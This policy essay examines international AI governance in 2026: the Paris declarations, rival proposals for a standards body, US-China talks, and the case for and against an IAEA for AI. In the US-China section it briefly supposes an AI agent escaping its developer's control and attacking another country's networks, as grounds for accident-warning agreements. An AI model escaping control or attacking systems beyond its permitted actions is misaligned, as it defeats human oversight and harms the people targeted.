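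Nearly all of the first signatories are user states, among them Kenya, Kazakhstan, Moldova and the UAE. They were mostly asking other countries' companies to accept tests, which demanded little of the signatories themselves. On Guzman's account of reputation, a state gains little credit from a promise that requires no sacrifice, and these governments did not even promise to pass a law. Still, the signatures show that many governments without a frontier developer want an outside body to set standards. They also asked for the access to expertise that small nuclear regulators get from the IAEA.

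Seven weeks later President Macron gathered a smaller group that included companies. The heads of state or government of nine countries signed the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026): Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

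In the declaration, governments, researchers and developers agreed to work towards a common framework for evaluating frontier models, supported by shared technical standards. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository of testing methods. That would help a health ministry with two AI specialists more than another set of principles would.

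The signatories committed to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". Under this clause, a national authority could recognise an international agency's standard instead of writing its own, much as the Dutch nuclear regulator refers applicants to IAEA requirements. But companies have no standard to comply with until an authority establishes or recognises one, and the signatories set no deadline for that.

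*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA objected that the text had no means of enforcement. The objection is fair, since nobody faces a penalty for ignoring the text. But American developers accepted obligations, including some about training and internal use, in a text their own government had not signed, which is new. The lack of an American government signature matters less if the developers keep these promises, but if they don't, none of the nine governments is well placed to find out what happened inside an American company.

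### Rival homes for a standard

Several groups have proposed where international AI standards should come from, and the proposals differ most on who would lead.

In May 2026, OpenAI backed a global AI body led by the United States, with China as a member (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog*, 2026, citing Bloomberg). In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an international forum that would set standards, analyse risks impartially, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). States that use AI developed elsewhere would then have a strong reason to adopt the standards, because doing so would give them access to the best models.

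In September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do, and for US state laws until Congress acts (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). An American law would cover most of the leading developers and could serve as the draft of an international text, but other countries would then be adopting rules they had little part in writing.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar suggestion to G7 leaders, but wanted the American-led body to cooperate with "the international democratic community", which would presumably exclude China. Brookings called the companies' offer self-serving, but advised the G7 to accept it and make the standards enforceable. The companies would benefit from a single set of rules that they help to write. Those rules could still be good, because the companies know the most about the systems, but a body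 that relied on them for both expertise and political support would find it hard to refuse their requests.

China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and says it wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) also argues for a UN-centred system. The report came out of the World Internet Conference, a body based in China, with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and several Western universities. It blames export controls and zero-sum thinking for the lack of cooperation, and argues that countries at every level of development should have a say. It also reports that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. That count comes from an OECD monitor that relies on news reports, so part of the rise reflects greater press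 interest in AI.

All UN member states met to discuss AI governance for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). In Shanghai ten days later, Secretary-General António Guterres thanked China for bringing countries together and praised President Xi's 2023 initiative on AI governance (Guterres, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*, 2026). He argued that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that every nation needed to take part, UN News (2026) reported. In November he asked countries to agree on a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to that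 deadline.

Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to promote AI standards. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Norway, whose prime minister was the first signatory listed on the September call, may be an ally. The two countries had agreed earlier that month to cooperate on AI, including its international governance (the UK government's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

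The best argument for Burnham's choice is the G20's membership, which is much smaller than the UN's and includes the United States, China and India, none of which signed either text that autumn. But the G20 decides by consensus and has no technical staff, so it could endorse a standard but would need another body to write it. Burnham has indicated that countries should agree on international principles before Britain passes a dedicated AI law. Britain would then have a text ready to adopt, but if the negotiations stall, it may have neither the principles nor the law.

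### Talks between Washington and Beijing

These proposals would achieve little in developer states without the American and Chinese governments, which so far have mostly held talks with each other. Their officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two sides talked again in July 2026, when, according to Reuters, Chinese officials defended training models on the outputs of stronger American ones.

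Accidents may be the easiest subject for a first agreement, because each government has reasons to want a prompt warning when the other has one. The Soviet Union took two days to announce the Chernobyl accident. Within five months, states had drafted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, and both superpowers signed it on the first day. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control and attacked the other side's networks, a similar notice could help that side recognise the attack as an accident.

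It is unclear how much detail either side would put in such a notice. Jeffrey Ding studied nuclear safety cooperation between the United States and its rivals, and found that countries needed a high degree of trust to share complex safety technology because each risked exposing sensitive information. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that use nuclear history to advise on AI, highlights this finding. An AI incident report could reveal what a country's best model can do. Washington and Beijing might therefore agree on a short warning and a shared severity scale well before they exchange any technical explanation.

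### The case for an IAEA for AI

Supporters of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA hope it could promote safe use, set standards, conduct research, help countries cooperate and verify compliance, according to Hatz. The IAEA's safety standards are voluntary, but its verification is mandatory for most states. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires them to conclude safeguards agreements, under which inspectors check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" often have these inspectors in mind.

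Belfield proposes an International AI Agency and a second agreement restricting trade in chips. The agency would build on the network of government AI safety institutes and begin by evaluating frontier models. It would then develop safeguards through the AI summits, monitor whether countries complied, and eventually try out inspections of data centres. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. Under the second agreement, only states with a certified system for regulating frontier AI could import the most advanced chips.

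Chips are an attractive point of control because few companies make them. Belfield calculated that each item on the main nuclear export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. A state that refused to regulate its developers would have few other places to buy chips. The chip rule would make a voluntary standard a condition of trade, putting strong pressure on user states. It would put less pressure on the United States, which controls much of the supply, and its effect on China would depend on how good China's own chips become.

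The argument also rests on Belfield's stated assumption that more computing power will continue to drive progress. This has held up only in part. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. Most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold Belfield described as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. An agency that watched only the largest training runs would have missed them. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so controlling chips would still have some effect.

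### The case against it

According to Hatz, critics make five main objections. The IAEA has struggled to enforce its own rules. Software is harder to monitor than uranium. AI develops faster than institutions respond. Private companies dominate the field, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. The world has no shared view of AI's dangers comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima.

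The first two objections are mainly about safeguards, and they are serious for anyone who wants inspectors to prove that no secret training run is under way. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, argued in 2023 that verification might become no harder than it was for nuclear arms if states checked the chips and prepared the methods early. Other researchers point out that chips emit no radiation to detect, and that a developer can release a trained model to the whole world at once, which has no nuclear equivalent. A body that only published voluntary standards could leave this dispute unresolved, just as the IAEA's safety staff do not depend on its weapons inspectors.

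Standards bodies can also be too slow for AI, because detailed guidance can go out of date before a committee approves it. The role of private companies is less of an obstacle to voluntary standards than to inspections, since companies often adopt international standards without waiting for a government, as they did with ISO/IEC 42001. However, a company can also stop following a standard when it becomes inconvenient.

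The lack of consensus is the hardest objection to answer, but the nuclear history is less encouraging than the comparison with Hiroshima implies. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international authority control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, even though everyone had seen what the bomb could do. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also covers, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the weapons out of other hands.

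The proposals from Altman and Hassabis carry a similar risk. Beijing could see a forum that the United States leads, and that decides who gets access to the technology, much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan. Including China, as OpenAI suggested in May, would help only if China also had a real say over the rules. The Chinese proposal has a similar problem, since American officials are unlikely to accept standards from an organisation that China founded and might host.

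Many of the researchers Hatz reviewed therefore expect several overlapping institutions, each borrowing from the IAEA, civil aviation or the UN's climate panel. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* describes AI governance as already fragmented. User states can manage with this, because a ministry in Nairobi can take its testing guide from one body and its incident form from another. Fragmentation is a bigger problem with developer states. If two bodies publish competing standards on the same question, a government that wants to protect its companies will choose the looser one and can truthfully say that it follows an international standard.

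Hatz still defends the comparison with nuclear power, arguing that researchers can learn from the differences as well as the similarities. The order of events is a neglected part of the history. The IAEA opened in 1957 without the inspection powers the NPT later gave it. It published its first safety manual, on handling radioactive isotopes, in 1958, when many countries used isotopes in hospitals and laboratories but very few had power reactors. It did not begin its main programme of standards for nuclear power plants until 1974.
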